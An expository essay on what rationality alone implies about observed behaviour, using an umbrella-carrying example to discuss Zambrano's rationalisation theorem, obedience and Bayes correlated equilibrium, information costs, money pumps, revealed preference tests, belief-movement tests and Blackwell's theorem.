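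The conditions in the representation theorems don't constrain behaviour here, because outcomes can be whole histories. Suppose somebody pays a penny to swap a red umbrella for a blue one, another to swap the blue one for a green one, and a third to swap the green one for the original red one. These preferences are circular and violate transitivity if the outcomes are umbrellas, but if the outcomes are whole histories, the person may have preferred a day with three swaps in it. No history occurs twice, so an observer can never see the person rank the same two histories in opposite ways.

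Zambrano keeps an ordinary utility function and tailors the beliefs, whereas the history construction tailors the utility function and makes the beliefs irrelevant. Newell rejected something very like the history construction when he refused to give the princess preferences that specified her actions directly.

One remedy is to restrict what utility can depend on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper about testing the beliefs that language models report, lets utility depend on the act and the state of the world but not on the information the agent has just received. Without this restriction, any pattern of action is "trivially rationalizable", even for an agent with no beliefs about the world, because a utility function could reward the agent for whatever it does in each situation. The restriction doesn't affect Zambrano's theorem, because his utility function already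 depends only on the act and the weather.

### Are the results trivial?

Zambrano concedes that the result is unsurprising on reflection and that many researchers already knew the idea behind it. He also calls complete ignorance of preferences and beliefs an extreme benchmark. The proof is short because the observer can choose the beliefs after seeing the behaviour.

The explanations are also useless for forecasting, however many days of behaviour they cover. After the three days of carrying, leaving and carrying, one prior gives a 3/4 chance of rain on Thursday and another gives 1/4. Both fit the record perfectly, but under the first the person will carry the umbrella on Thursday, and under the second they won't.

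This is a good reason not to believe that the person really has such a prior, but it is no objection to the theorem, which is about how little follows from rationality alone. Zambrano stated something so obvious because economists often argue for abandoning expected utility theory on the grounds that real people's behaviour seems inconsistent with it. Every such argument needs a premise about what people want or believe. For example, a commuter who gets soaked three times in a week, with an umbrella hanging by the door at home, looks irrational only if we assume they dislike getting wet and had some reason to expect rain.

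Neither Bayesian updating nor the expected utility rule forbids a prior that matches the agent's own future acts day by day. A critic could object that nobody has such a prior, which is probably true, but that is a fact about people and not a requirement of either rule. Zambrano compares his result to a principle from the philosophy of science that evidence never contradicts a theory's core assumptions taken alone. In practice, he says, economists add auxiliary assumptions and get testable predictions from the combination.

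### What the observer would need to know

Zambrano also considers how much an observer would have to know about the agent's beliefs for his theorem to fail. The theorem still holds if the observer knows that the agent has considered every possible sequence of weather, because the construction already assumes this.

Suppose the observer also knows that the person regards the days as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many wet and dry days it contains, not on their order. Exchangeability rules out the prior in the table, which gives rain, dry, rain a probability of 27/64 and rain, rain, dry only 3/64. But the person may have been certain from the start that the chance of rain is the same every day, say 0.3, and may have a utility function that makes carrying and leaving the umbrella equally good at that chance. Agent A would be in this position if carrying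 an umbrella had a utility of −3 instead of −2. Every sequence of acts would then be optimal, so the theorem still holds.

It fails if the observer also knows that the person is unsure of the chance of rain and has a prior spread over all the values from 0 to 1. Such a person learns from experience, and their forecast approaches the true frequency as the record grows. If they start out thinking every value equally likely, and 30 of the first 98 days are wet, they will put the chance of rain on the next day at 0.31.

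Suppose that frequency is 0.3, and the person goes on switching between carrying and leaving the umbrella for ever. With a threshold of 0.2, they should eventually carry it every day, and with a threshold of 0.8 they should eventually stop carrying it. They could keep switching only if their threshold were exactly 0.3, and they would have needed that threshold before they knew how often it rained. Zambrano concludes that no utility function independent of the true frequency can rationalise a record like this. Carrying an umbrella every day can still be rationalised, since the person's threshold may be very low.

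An observer can also learn more by changing the menu. Zambrano credits Larry Epstein with the point that refuting expected utility theory requires choices from at least two menus, made while the agent holds the same belief. The umbrella record doesn't meet this requirement because the menu is the same every day and the person's belief may change overnight. Epstein's *Are probabilities used in markets?* (2000) identifies a pattern in investors' demand for assets that is inconsistent with preferences based on probabilities, and presents it as a market version of a well-known experiment by Daniel Ellsberg.

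In one form of Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is either green or blue. The subject first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on green, and then between a bet on "red or blue" and a bet on "green or blue". The typical subject picks red in the first choice and "green or blue" in the second. The first choice implies that the subject considers red more likely than green. Both bets in the second choice include blue, so that choice implies that the subject considers green more likely than red. Either choice alone is consistent with expected utility theory, but no single set of probabilities for the three colours fits both.

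Even this doesn't settle the matter, because the experimenter cannot see which possibilities the subject has in mind, as Grabiszewski (2016) points out in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*. Suppose the subject gives each colour a probability of 0.33 and reserves 0.01 for a fourth state in which the bets on red and on "green or blue" win and the other two lose. Red then has a 0.34 chance of winning against 0.33 for green, and "green or blue" has a 0.67 chance against 0.66 for "red or blue", so both choices maximise expected utility. Grabiszewski shows that the probability of the fourth state can be as small as we like. He suggests that this state might reflect a misunderstanding of the bets or an arithmetic mistake. In a related defence of the theory, the subject suspects that the experimenter is malevolent.

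Grabiszewski's method works only if the subject's preferences are complete and transitive, and it can't handle someone who prefers a gamble to the certainty of its best prize. Even that preference can be reasonable. His example is Ann, who expects a good holiday in Georgia but chooses Hawaii, which could be good or bad, because she has never been there and wants to find out what it is like. He says an experimenter could refute the theory only by placing the original choices inside a larger experiment, with further bets showing that the subject assigns zero probability to all the extra states.

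Experiments with many menus count against the theory in its usual form. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, tested people's choices in market settings, where a change in prices changes what a person can afford. Most subjects made choices consistent with maximising some utility function over the available options. They also responded to price changes in the direction expected utility theory predicts, but not to the degree it requires. The findings were essentially the same for students in a laboratory and for a general sample of the US population. Unless these subjects had in mind possibilities that the experimenters had left out, no single set of probabilities and utilities for money explains their choices.

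## What can be predicted when only one of the two is known?

An observer who knows what A wants, but not what A knows, can predict more than an observer who knows neither. Suppose, as in the first section, that getting soaked lowers A's utility by 10 and carrying the umbrella lowers it by 2. A then carries the umbrella whenever A's probability of rain is above 0.2. The observer does not know whether A reads a forecast, looks at the sky or asks a neighbour.

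### Dominated acts

The safest prediction is that A won't choose a dominated act, such as carrying an umbrella and never opening it. Some dominated acts are harder to spot. The previous section's street trader, who maximises expected money, never stocks newspapers, although neither umbrellas nor ice cream earns more than newspapers in both kinds of weather. Tossing a coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream has an expected return of £5 whether it rains or not, while newspapers earn £4, so the coin toss dominates newspapers.

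De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, start from a general version of this result, the Wald–Pearce lemma. By this lemma, an act is never the best choice under any belief exactly when some other act, or some random choice between acts, has a higher expected utility in every state of the world. One direction is easy, since an alternative that is better in every state is better on any average of the states. The other direction is more surprising. If each belief makes some alternative better than newspapers, then a single alternative is better whatever the belief. The proof uses a game in which the trader picks an alternative and nature picks the chance of rain that makes newspapers look best by comparison. By the minimax theorem for such games, it makes no difference who moves first.

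Neither of A's two acts is dominated. A should carry the umbrella if rain is likely and leave it if rain is unlikely, so the observer can't predict what A will do on any one day. If A carries it, the observer learns only that A put the chance of rain at 0.2 or more.

### How often A has to carry the umbrella

The observer can say more over many days. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and A's probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on one in ten of the days when A puts the chance of rain at 0.1. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Zambrano's theorem does not make it, so his umbrella carrier could expect rain through 100 dry days in a row.

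Suppose that 300 of 1,000 days are rainy and 700 are dry. Whenever A leaves the umbrella at home, A puts the chance of rain at 0.2 or less. Rain can therefore fall on at most 20 per cent of the days when the umbrella stays at home, or one rainy day for every four dry ones. Since there are only 700 dry days, A can leave it at home on at most 175 rainy days. A must carry it on at least the other 125 rainy days, which are 41.7 per cent of the rainy days and 12.5 per cent of all days. A carries it on exactly 12.5 per cent of all days only if A leaves it at home on every dry day.

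These limits can't be improved, because A reaches them under one possible pattern of forecasts. Suppose the forecaster predicts "wet" before 125 of the rainy days and "dry" before all the others. After a "dry" forecast, the chance of rain is 175 ÷ 875, or exactly 0.2, and A can rationally leave the umbrella. There is no upper limit below 100 per cent, because with no forecast A puts the chance of rain at 0.3 every morning and always carries the umbrella.

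Agent B, who carries an umbrella only if the chance of rain is at least 0.8, has an upper limit instead. B can carry it on at most one dry day for every four rainy ones, so on at most 300 rainy days and 75 dry ones, or 37.5 per cent of all days. B may also never carry it. An observer who knows that someone is either A or B, and sees them carry an umbrella on half of all days, can conclude that the person is A without knowing anything about the forecasts that person sees.

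The argument used only the share of rainy days among those on which A acted in a certain way. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, call the general requirement obedience. Suppose an adviser who knows something about the weather tells A each morning only "carry" or "leave". The advice is obedient if A never does better by ignoring it, given what it reveals about the chance of rain. Whatever A's real sources of information, an adviser could replace them by announcing the act A would have chosen anyway. So the observer only has to check whether each act is optimal given what taking it reveals about the weather, without considering every possible forecast. The adviser need not exist, and Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, emphasise this metaphorical use more than cases with a real adviser.

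In one example, a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays gains 0.9 if it is solvent and loses 1 if it is not, while withdrawing gives 0. With no information, the depositor withdraws. To prevent this, a regulator can design a stress test that every solvent bank passes, along with 90 per cent of insolvent ones. After a pass, the expected gain and loss from staying are equal, so the depositor is willing to stay. Depending on the test, a depositor with these preferences may withdraw every time or in as few as 5 per cent of cases. No test can make the depositor stay every time, because that would lose money on average.

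If the observer knows part of A's information, the limits are tighter. Suppose A always sees the forecast from the first section, which predicts "wet" before 237 of the rainy days and 133 of the dry ones, and may have other information as well. After a "wet" forecast, A can leave the umbrella at home on at most the 133 dry days and about 33 rainy ones, so A carries it on at least 204 days. After a "dry" forecast, only 63 days are rainy, so A can carry the umbrella on those and at most 252 dry days. The share of days on which A carries the umbrella must therefore be between about 20 and 69 per cent, rather than between 12.5 and 100 per cent. Bergemann and Morris prove that the range always shrinks when agents start with more information, using a definition of "more information" that generalises an ordering by the statistician David Blackwell.

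In games, an act also reveals something about what the other players will do. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extend obedience to this case. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over states of the world, the players' initial information and their acts, such that each player's act is optimal given that player's own initial information and own act. They prove that these are exactly the outcomes that can arise in an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium when the players may have extra information that the observer can't see. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* applies the theorem to auctions<br>

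where this 2017 paper leaves open what the bidders know.

### Testing a record of choices

An observer who records both the weather and A's acts can test whether A's behaviour is rational. Suppose A leaves the umbrella at home on 400 dry days and 120 rainy ones. A then carries it on 48 per cent of all days and 60 per cent of rainy ones, well within both limits. But it rains on 23 per cent of the days when A leaves it at home. A loses 1,200 from the soakings and would have lost only 1,040 by carrying the umbrella on all 520 of those days, so no forecasts can make this record optimal for A.

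In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2011) use a test called No Improving Action Switches, which checks whether a decision-maker could gain by replacing one act with another every time they chose the first. They prove that a single decision-maker's choices are consistent with rational expectations and some unseen information exactly when no such switch would help.

In their set-up, the observer need not know the utilities in advance. Suppose a person chooses between two positions on a screen, one hiding prize A and the other prize B, and A is on the left 80 per cent of the time. The person picks left and right equally often, wherever A is. Someone who prefers A would do better by always choosing left, and someone who prefers B would do better by always choosing right. Only a person who doesn't care which prize they get could rationally choose this way. So even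 when tastes and information are both unknown, rational expectations can rule out some behaviour, provided that utility depends only on the prize and the observer knows where the prizes were.

Other records of choices look irrational but pass the test. Suppose each prize is equally likely to be on either side, and a person gets the first prize 90 per cent of the time when it is on the left but only 30 per cent of the time when it is on the right. Their preference seems to reverse when the prizes swap sides. But when they pick left, they get the first prize 56 per cent of the time, and when they pick right, they get it 75 per cent of the time, so someone who prefers the first prize would not gain by switching sides in either case. In Caplin and Martin's experiments, subjects made many mistakes in every treatment, but their choices always passed the test.

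The test becomes much weaker if the observer sees only how often the person gets each prize, not where the prizes were. The person then only has to do better on average than someone who picks at random. A stricter test is possible for people with a fixed set of ways to pay attention. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows that they must also be unable to gain by switching how they use their attention.

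### Choices made in sequence

Information often arrives between choices. In an example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If the executive invests in both rounds, the project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones.

| | Never invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
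| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Investing and then pulling back is worse than never investing, whatever the conditions. But an executive can rationally do it after getting good news before the first round and bad news before the second. The executive can't follow the advice "don't invest if you are going to pull back" because they don't know, when they first invest, whether they will pull back.

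De Oliveira and Lamba therefore consider only alternatives that the agent could follow at the time. Their deviation rules specify what to do instead of each planned act, using only the acts planned up to that point. A rule that tells the executive not to invest must apply both to projects they would have completed and to those they would have abandoned. A sequence of acts is truly dominated if some deviation rule improves on it in every state and never makes any other sequence worse. The rule against investing fails this test because it gives up a gain of 2 on completed projects in good conditions. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that an observer who knows the utility function can rule out a sequence exactly when it is truly dominated.

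Some sequences fail the test. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It can also wait, which multiplies its eventual earnings by a factor δ below 1. Waiting earns at most 5δ, while choosing now by coin toss earns 4 on average, whichever technology is right. If δ is below 0.8, no information can justify waiting. An observer who doesn't know δ but sees a rational firm wait can therefore infer that δ is at least 0.8.

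With data on many firms, the observer can work out an upper limit on how often executives pull back. Suppose a share *g* of them do so and the rest invest twice. If they had all refused to invest, each of those who pulled back would have saved 1, and each of the others would have lost at most 2. If *g* were greater than 2(1 − *g*), refusing would have been better on average, so *g* can't be more than two-thirds. With some information, exactly two-thirds of them can pull back. Suppose three projects in six are good, and after the first round the executives get encouraging news about two of the good ones and discouraging news about the other four. Those with discouraging news have a one-in-four chance of success, so they expect to lose 1 whether they continue or not, and they may as well pull back.

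This limit assumes that the executives get their news independently. If they all read the same optimistic report and then the same pessimistic one, they could all rationally pull back. De Oliveira and Lamba also assume that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what it does. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends their result to agents who learn from their own actions, as an executive might learn about a project by starting it.

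### When the observer knows the information instead

Suppose the observer knows exactly which forecasts a person sees but not what the person wants. With two forecasts, "wet" and "dry", all four umbrella policies are still possible, because the person might like getting wet. With the three forecasts in Poole and Mackworth's example, two of the eight policies are impossible, unless the person is indifferent between carrying and leaving the umbrella after every forecast. The expected gain from carrying it changes at a constant rate as the chance of rain rises, and "cloudy" implies a chance of rain between those for "sunny" and "rainy". Carrying therefore can't be better after "cloudy" and worse after both of the others, which excludes carrying the umbrella only after "cloudy". The same reasoning excludes leaving it only after "cloudy".

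People also choose how much to find out. An observer may know the cost of learning about the weather without knowing what anyone has learned. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2023) examines what such an observer can infer about behaviour. In its model, an agent chooses what to learn, incurs its cost, and then acts. The observer knows the cost of each kind of information and sees the agent's stochastic choice rule, which gives the probability of each act in each state of the world. For example, someone who follows the first section's forecast carries an umbrella on 79 per cent of rainy days and 19 per cent of dry ones.

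Lipnowski and Ravid prove that information costs alone put no testable restriction on choices from one menu. Any stochastic choice rule with a finite information cost is either optimal for some utility function or arbitrarily close to one that is. The observer can explain the behaviour by choosing a utility function that makes the marginal benefit of attention equal to its marginal cost.

Mutual information, a common measure of information cost, is zero if the agent learns nothing and rises as the agent's posteriors move further from the prior. With this cost, the rule of carrying on 79 per cent of rainy days and 19 per cent of dry ones is optimal if carrying is better than leaving by 1.86 on rainy days and worse by 0.92 on dry ones, in units of the information cost. The reverse rule, carrying on 21 per cent of rainy days and 81 per cent of dry ones, is optimal if carrying is worse by 1.86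 on rainy days and better by 0.92 on dry ones.

Information costs do rule out a few exact patterns. When the cost is based on mutual information, nobody should carry an umbrella on every rainy day and no dry ones, because the last step to certainty costs too much. But carrying one on 99.9 per cent of rainy days and 0.1 per cent of dry ones is allowed, and no finite record could reliably distinguish every such near-perfect rule from perfect accuracy. The result also doesn't depend on indifference. Someone who carries an umbrella on exactly 30 per cent of days whatever the weather must be indifferent, but someone who does so on 30 per cent of rainy days and 31 per cent of dry ones need not be. Lipnowski and Ravid prove this more general result when extra information always costs something, there are at least as many states as acts, and the agent has enough freedom in what to learn.

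### From a large menu to a smaller one

The same costs become much more useful once the observer has seen a choice from a large menu. Lipnowski and Ravid give a numerical example with three acts and three equally likely states. The acts could be taking an umbrella, going without one and taking a taxi, and the states could be a gale, rain and fine weather. In each kind of weather, a different act is the least popular.

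| | Umbrella | No umbrella | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gale | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Rain | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Fine weather | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Suppose information costs follow mutual information. The person uses each of the three acts a third of the time overall, so we can calculate the differences in utility from the ratios within each row. In a gale, going without an umbrella is twice as common as taking one, so the utility difference is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. In rain, the difference is the same size in the other direction, and in fine weather the two acts are equally good. If the taxis go on strike, these two acts are still equally common overall, so the ratios between them stay the same. The person should then take the umbrella on a third of days with a gale, two-thirds of rainy days and half of fine days. In other cases, removing an act can change how common the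 others are relative to each other, which changes the ratios.

The method works because a rational agent becomes more accurate only until the cost of a little more accuracy equals the benefit. If the observer knows the cost function and the agent sometimes chooses each act in every state, the observer can infer how much the acts differ in utility within each state. These differences are enough to calculate the best behaviour for every smaller menu. The observer can't infer how much better off the agent is in fine weather than in a gale, but that is the same for every act and doesn't affect the choice.

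Lipnowski and Ravid's theorem requires a smooth cost function that becomes infinitely steep as the agent approaches certainty that some state is impossible. Even then, it doesn't cover every stochastic choice rule, because a few utility functions make several rules equally good. But any rule it doesn't cover is arbitrarily close to rules for which the predictions are unique.

The predictions can also be used to test the cost function. Suppose the cost is the square of mutual information instead. The person learns less when choosing between two acts, so a little extra information adds less to the cost than before, and they should respond to the weather more than the one-third and two-thirds figures imply. An observer can distinguish between these cost functions with records from both menus, but not with a record from only one.

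Predicting choices from a large menu is harder when the observer has only seen choices from a small one. If the person has only chosen between taking an umbrella and going without, the observer knows nothing about how much they like taxis. If taxis were available but the person never took one, the observer learns only that taxis weren't attractive enough to use, and can't calculate how often the person would take one if the umbrella were lost.

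### The data each prediction needs

The two directions differ in when the observer can start making predictions.

| What the observer knows | What the observer records | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A's utilities | Nothing | A won't choose a dominated act |
| A's utilities, and that it rains on 30% of days | Nothing | A carries the umbrella on at least 12.5% of days |
| A's utilities | Acts and weather over many days | A test of whether any information could explain the record |
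| Information costs | Acts and weather, from one menu | No testable restriction |
| Information costs | Acts and weather, from a large menu | Often, the exact frequency of each act in every smaller menu |

An observer who knows the agent's utilities can make predictions before seeing any behaviour, because information can't change how often it rains. Forecasts may separate the rainy days from the dry ones well or badly, but there are 300 rainy days either way. When the utilities are unknown, the observer has no such constraint, and can independently choose how valuable an umbrella is in the rain and how annoying it is in dry weather to fit the behaviour.

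However, once the observer has seen behaviour in every state, knowing the person's information costs can allow an exact prediction where knowing their utilities allowed only a range. The observer can work out the utilities from choices on the large menu, and so knows both utilities and information costs when predicting a choice from a smaller menu. The prediction assumes that both stay the same when the menu changes.

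The 12.5 per cent minimum also depends on the climate and on what A believes about it. Where it rains on 20 per cent of days or fewer, A may never carry an umbrella. If A wrongly believes that it hardly ever rains, there is no minimum in any climate. The observer therefore needs to know the climate and have some reason to think that A knows it too, which is more likely if A has lived there for years than if A arrived yesterday.

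## Which requirements of rationality hold for every agent?

Every prediction in the previous section depended on facts about A, the person with the umbrella, such as how much A dislikes getting wet or how hard it is to learn about the weather. Philosophers and economists have also proposed requirements that mention no particular goals or evidence. These concern the consistency of an agent's choices, changes in its beliefs, and the value of information. If any of them restricts what an agent does, rationality alone rules out some behaviour.

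### Circular preferences

In the earlier example, someone pays a penny for each of three umbrella swaps, from red to blue to green and back to red. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they use such cases to argue that rational preferences must be transitive.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a new professor choosing among three contracts. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays much more. But the professor also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the professor has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

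Someone who knows the whole scheme in advance can avoid this loss. Suppose the person with the red umbrella knows that there will be three offers and that only the last will cost a penny. At the last offer, they would pay the penny to trade the green umbrella for the red one. Trading blue for green at the second offer would therefore leave them with the red umbrella and a penny less. They would rather keep the blue one, so they will refuse the second offer. The first offer is then a simple choice between red and blue, so they take the blue umbrella, which they prefer, and lose nothing.

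Gustafsson's answer is to rearrange the offers. The person again starts with the red umbrella, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First | They pay a penny and keep the red umbrella | They get the second offer |
| Second | They swap red for green | They get the third offer |
| Third | They swap red for blue | They keep the red umbrella for free |

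At the third offer, they would take the blue umbrella, since they prefer it to the red one. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to blue, and they prefer green, so they would accept. Refusing the first would lead to green, and they would rather have the red umbrella and lose a penny, so they pay a penny for an umbrella they already own. They could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer. In a longer version, the loss can exceed a million dollars.

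This argument assumes that the person judges each offer only by what can still happen, ignoring past choices and plans. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that an agent who recognises the trap can refuse to trade, even if it prefers what is offered at the time. Gustafsson argues that sticking to a plan like this has its own problems. But a person who did it would keep their circular preferences and lose no money, and an observer would see only that they went home with a red umbrella.

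The argument has other gaps. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, points out that it assumes the person will stay willing to pay, though that willingness may shrink as they get poorer. It also deals with choices between two options, and doesn't show why preferences between pairs should determine a choice from a larger menu.

The money pump also supports a slightly weaker requirement than transitivity. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, show that an agent avoids the pump exactly when its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For example, someone might like red at least as much as blue, and blue at least as much as green, but be unable to compare red with green. These preferences violate transitivity, but they never lead from green back to red, so a swindler has no cycle to exploit. If the agent can compare every pair of options,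 the two requirements are equivalent.

### Testing a shopper's record

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed looking for contradictions in what people buy. Suppose a shopper makes these purchases in two successive weeks.

| | Price of an umbrella | Price of a hat | Purchase | Amount spent | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
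| Week 1 | £5 | £10 | 1 umbrella, 2 hats | £25 | £20 |
| Week 2 | £10 | £5 | 2 umbrellas, 1 hat | £25 | £20 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought the week 2 combination and had £5 left for another umbrella. If more is better, they must strictly prefer the week 1 combination. The same reasoning applied to week 2 gives the opposite preference.

The general test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. It applies to chains of purchases in which, at each step, the shopper could have afforded the next purchase instead. A record fails if such a chain leads back to its starting point and, at one or more steps, the next purchase would have cost less than the shopper spent. According to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, as stated in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), a record passes exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains all of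 it.

The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) constructs a utility function from the prices and purchases. Suppose the prices are as before, but the shopper buys three umbrellas and one hat in week 1 and one umbrella and three hats in week 2. Each purchase costs £25, and the other would have cost £35 that week, so there is no contradiction. A utility function that explains both purchases assigns each combination its cost at week 1 prices or at week 2 prices, whichever is lower. Both purchases then have a utility of 25. Anything else the shopper could have afforded in either week costs at most £25 at that week's prices, so its utility can't be higher.

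Afriat's test rules out some behaviour without specifying how much the shopper likes hats, but it does assume that shoppers prefer more to less. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives a weaker form of this assumption, called local nonsatiation, under which the shopper would always prefer some slightly different combination of goods. Without even the weaker form, the test rules nothing out. Someone who needs exactly three presents, and doesn't care what they are or how much money is left over, could rationally make both purchases in the table. Hammond adds that people can have too much of goods such as wine. "More is better" is therefore an auxiliary assumption, even though it is true of most shoppers most of the time.

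### Beliefs that move too much

Bayesian updating seems to require less knowledge about the agent, because it doesn't refer to wants. Before an agent sees new evidence, the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal its prior. Suppose agent A gives rain a 0.3 chance. A thinks there is a 0.63 chance that the forecast will be "dry", which would lower this to 0.1, and a 0.37 chance that it will be "wet", which would raise it to about 0.64. The weighted average is 0.3. If A expected to end up at 0.4 whatever the forecast, A should already give rain a 0.4 chance.

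An agent that breaks this rule can accept trades that together guarantee a loss. Suppose A's probability of rain is 0.3 tonight and will be 0.4 tomorrow morning, whatever happens. A ticket pays £1 if it rains. Tonight A thinks 30p is a fair price and sells one to a bookmaker. In the morning A buys it back for 40p, and is 10p poorer whether or not it rains. Such arguments, called Dutch books, work like money pumps but apply to probabilities.

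To check whether someone updates correctly, an observer normally needs to know what evidence the person saw and what it implied. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a test that requires neither. It compares how much the person's probability moves with how much more certain the person becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability over time. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability, so it is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

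| Forecast | Chance | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 0.63 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| "Wet" | 0.37 | 0.116 | −0.020 |
| Average | | 0.068 | 0.068 |

After a "wet" forecast, A is less certain than before, but the averages still match.

If the person eventually learns the truth, all the initial uncertainty disappears, so expected movement equals that initial uncertainty. For a prior of 0.5, that is 0.25. Someone who learns the answer at once moves by 0.5, which squared is 0.25. Someone else might first move to 0.75 and then learn the answer. The answer has a 75% chance of confirming the first move, for a total movement of 0.125, and a 25% chance of overturning it, for a total of 0.625. The average is again 0.25.

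A single series of beliefs can therefore look suspicious if it moves too much. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5 per cent chance of a total movement above 5, because a higher chance would push the average movement above its maximum of 0.25. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin reduce this threshold to about 2.07 with a more complicated proof. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 exceed that. There is no comparable minimum for a single series, since a Bayesian who sees a long run of weak, reassuring evidence can reach certainty with hardly any movement.

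Augenblick and Rabin also applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Ignoring prior odds and overreacting to news both cause excess movement. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movements came much closer to matching the gain in certainty once they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

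A coherent agent can still fail this test by being badly calibrated or very unlucky. The equality holds for averages calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so it holds in real data only if the agent's prior matches the real frequencies. Zambrano's umbrella carrier believes every morning for 100 dry days that the chance of rain is 0.75, and updates without error. Each evening, the probability of rain that day falls from 0.75 to 0, a movement of 0.5625, while uncertainty falls by only 0.1875. Over the 100 days, movement is three times the reduction in uncertainty, so the test rejects the hypothesis that this person is Bayesian, although they are a Bayesian with a terrible prior.

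The test also misses some mistakes. A person who always goes from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the evidence, breaks the rule about average posteriors but passes the test, because their movement and reduction in uncertainty are both 1/16. The test also needs probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. A person might instead report only the profit or loss they expect a business to make, to an observer who knows no limit on either. Any series of reports is then likely under some set of beliefs, because small chances of an enormous profit and of an enormous loss can justify large swings in both directions.

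Even where the test works, the observer needs to know the agent's probabilities. Someone who sees only acts is back with Zambrano's theorem.

### When one source of information is better for everyone

Agents usually disagree about what information is worth, as A and B did about the forecast. But some sources of information are at least as good as others for every agent. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that identifies these sources.

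Suppose a neighbour listens to A's forecast each morning and passes it on, but reverses it one time in ten. The neighbour says "dry" before about 75 per cent of dry days and 27 per cent of rainy ones, compared with 81 and 21 per cent for the forecast. The neighbour's report is a garbled version of the forecast, meaning that one could produce it by altering the forecast at random, without looking at the weather. By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as good as a second for every utility function, prior and menu exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first.

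The easy half to prove is that the forecast is worth at least as much as the neighbour's report, since anyone with the forecast could misread it on purpose one time in ten and then do whatever they would have done with the report. The harder half is that if one source is not a garbled version of another, some agent with some menu does better with the first than with the second. The proof of this half resembles that of the Wald–Pearce lemma.

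Most pairs of sources don't meet Blackwell's condition in either direction. For example, a cautious forecaster might predict "wet" before every rainy day and half the dry ones. A "dry" forecast then guarantees dry weather, but after a "wet" one the chance of rain is only 0.46. For person D, a soaking has a utility of −4 and carrying the umbrella −2, so D's threshold is 0.5. The table gives each person's average daily loss of utility when they make the best use of a forecast.

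| | Original forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A (threshold 0.2) | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| D (threshold 0.5) | 0.99 | 1.20 |

A should choose the cautious forecaster, and D should choose the original one. An observer who didn't know their preferences could predict only that neither would pay the neighbour for a garbled report when the forecast itself was free.

Blackwell's theorem is about an agent whose choices don't affect how anybody else behaves. In games, more information can make people worse off. Suppose one street trader sells umbrellas and earns £10 if it rains, while another sells ice cream and earns £10 if it is dry. Each kind of weather is equally likely, and each trader's utility is the square root of their earnings. If they agree in advance to split the takings, each gets £5 for certain, with a utility of about 2.24. If both hear a free, perfectly accurate forecast before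 they make the agreement, the trader who is going to earn £10 will refuse to share, so each trader's expected utility before the forecast is only about 1.58. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

The theorem also assumes that agents maximise expected utility. An agent with the attitude to risk that Buchak permits may sometimes turn down free information even when nobody else is involved. Some people would also rather not know the result of a medical test or the end of a film, because their utility depends on the information itself and not only on what they do with it.

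### Which differences may an agent care about?

The philosopher John Broome imagines a case that raises a difficulty for the rules about choice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences seem to run in a circle, but Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains how Maurice can defend them. Staying at home would make him look like a coward if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. If these are two different outcomes, Maurice has four options in a consistent order, from most to least preferred: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

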